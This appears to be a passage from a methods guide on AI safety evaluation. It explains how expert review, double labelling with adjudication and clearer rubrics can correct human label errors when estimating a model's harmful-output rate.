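For a safety score, the most practical remedy is to have an expert review some of the labels. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the weighting used for judge errors to labeller errors. The simplest version of their method also applies the corrected-value formula of design-based supervised learning to the human labels, with the labeller's answer replacing the judge's verdict and the expert's answer replacing the gold label. The corrected labels then replace the gold labels in the usual correction for judge errors.

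Expert review is most useful where the label and the judge's verdict differ. In a typical sample of 300 outputs from Model A, with 5% random label errors, they would differ on about 42. Reviewing all of these would lower the labelled rate from 14% to 10.4%. The remaining error comes from outputs that the labeller and the judge both got wrong, so the expert also has to review a random share of the outputs where they agree. If that share is one third, each mistake found there counts three times.

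The method assumes that the expert is always right and that the evaluator knows every review probability. In simulations by Chew and Williams, it reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels. The first labellers' labels add some precision, but an evaluator who can get enough expert labels could use those alone.

Without an expert, two people can label every output and a third can settle disagreements. If each person independently mislabels 5% of outputs, this would lower Model A's labelled rate from 14% to 10.6%. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the labelled rate would fall from 5.9% to 1.7%. The third person would read only about 29 of 300 outputs. This method fails when labellers depart from the intended policy for the same reason, such as an ambiguous rule about refusals that contain practical detail. The evaluator then needs a clearer rubric,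 which two people can test on a small pilot set before the main labelling. The rubric should also specify whether an answer has to work to count as harmful, and the evaluator should report which rule the labellers followed alongside the published score.

To check whether label errors depend on the model, an expert can review a random sample of labelled outputs from both models without knowing which model wrote each one. The evaluator then compares the labellers' error rates on the two models, using the same tests as for a judge. The expert needs more time than the labellers had, or better tools for checking whether an answer works. Otherwise, a convincing answer could mislead the expert as well as the labellers.
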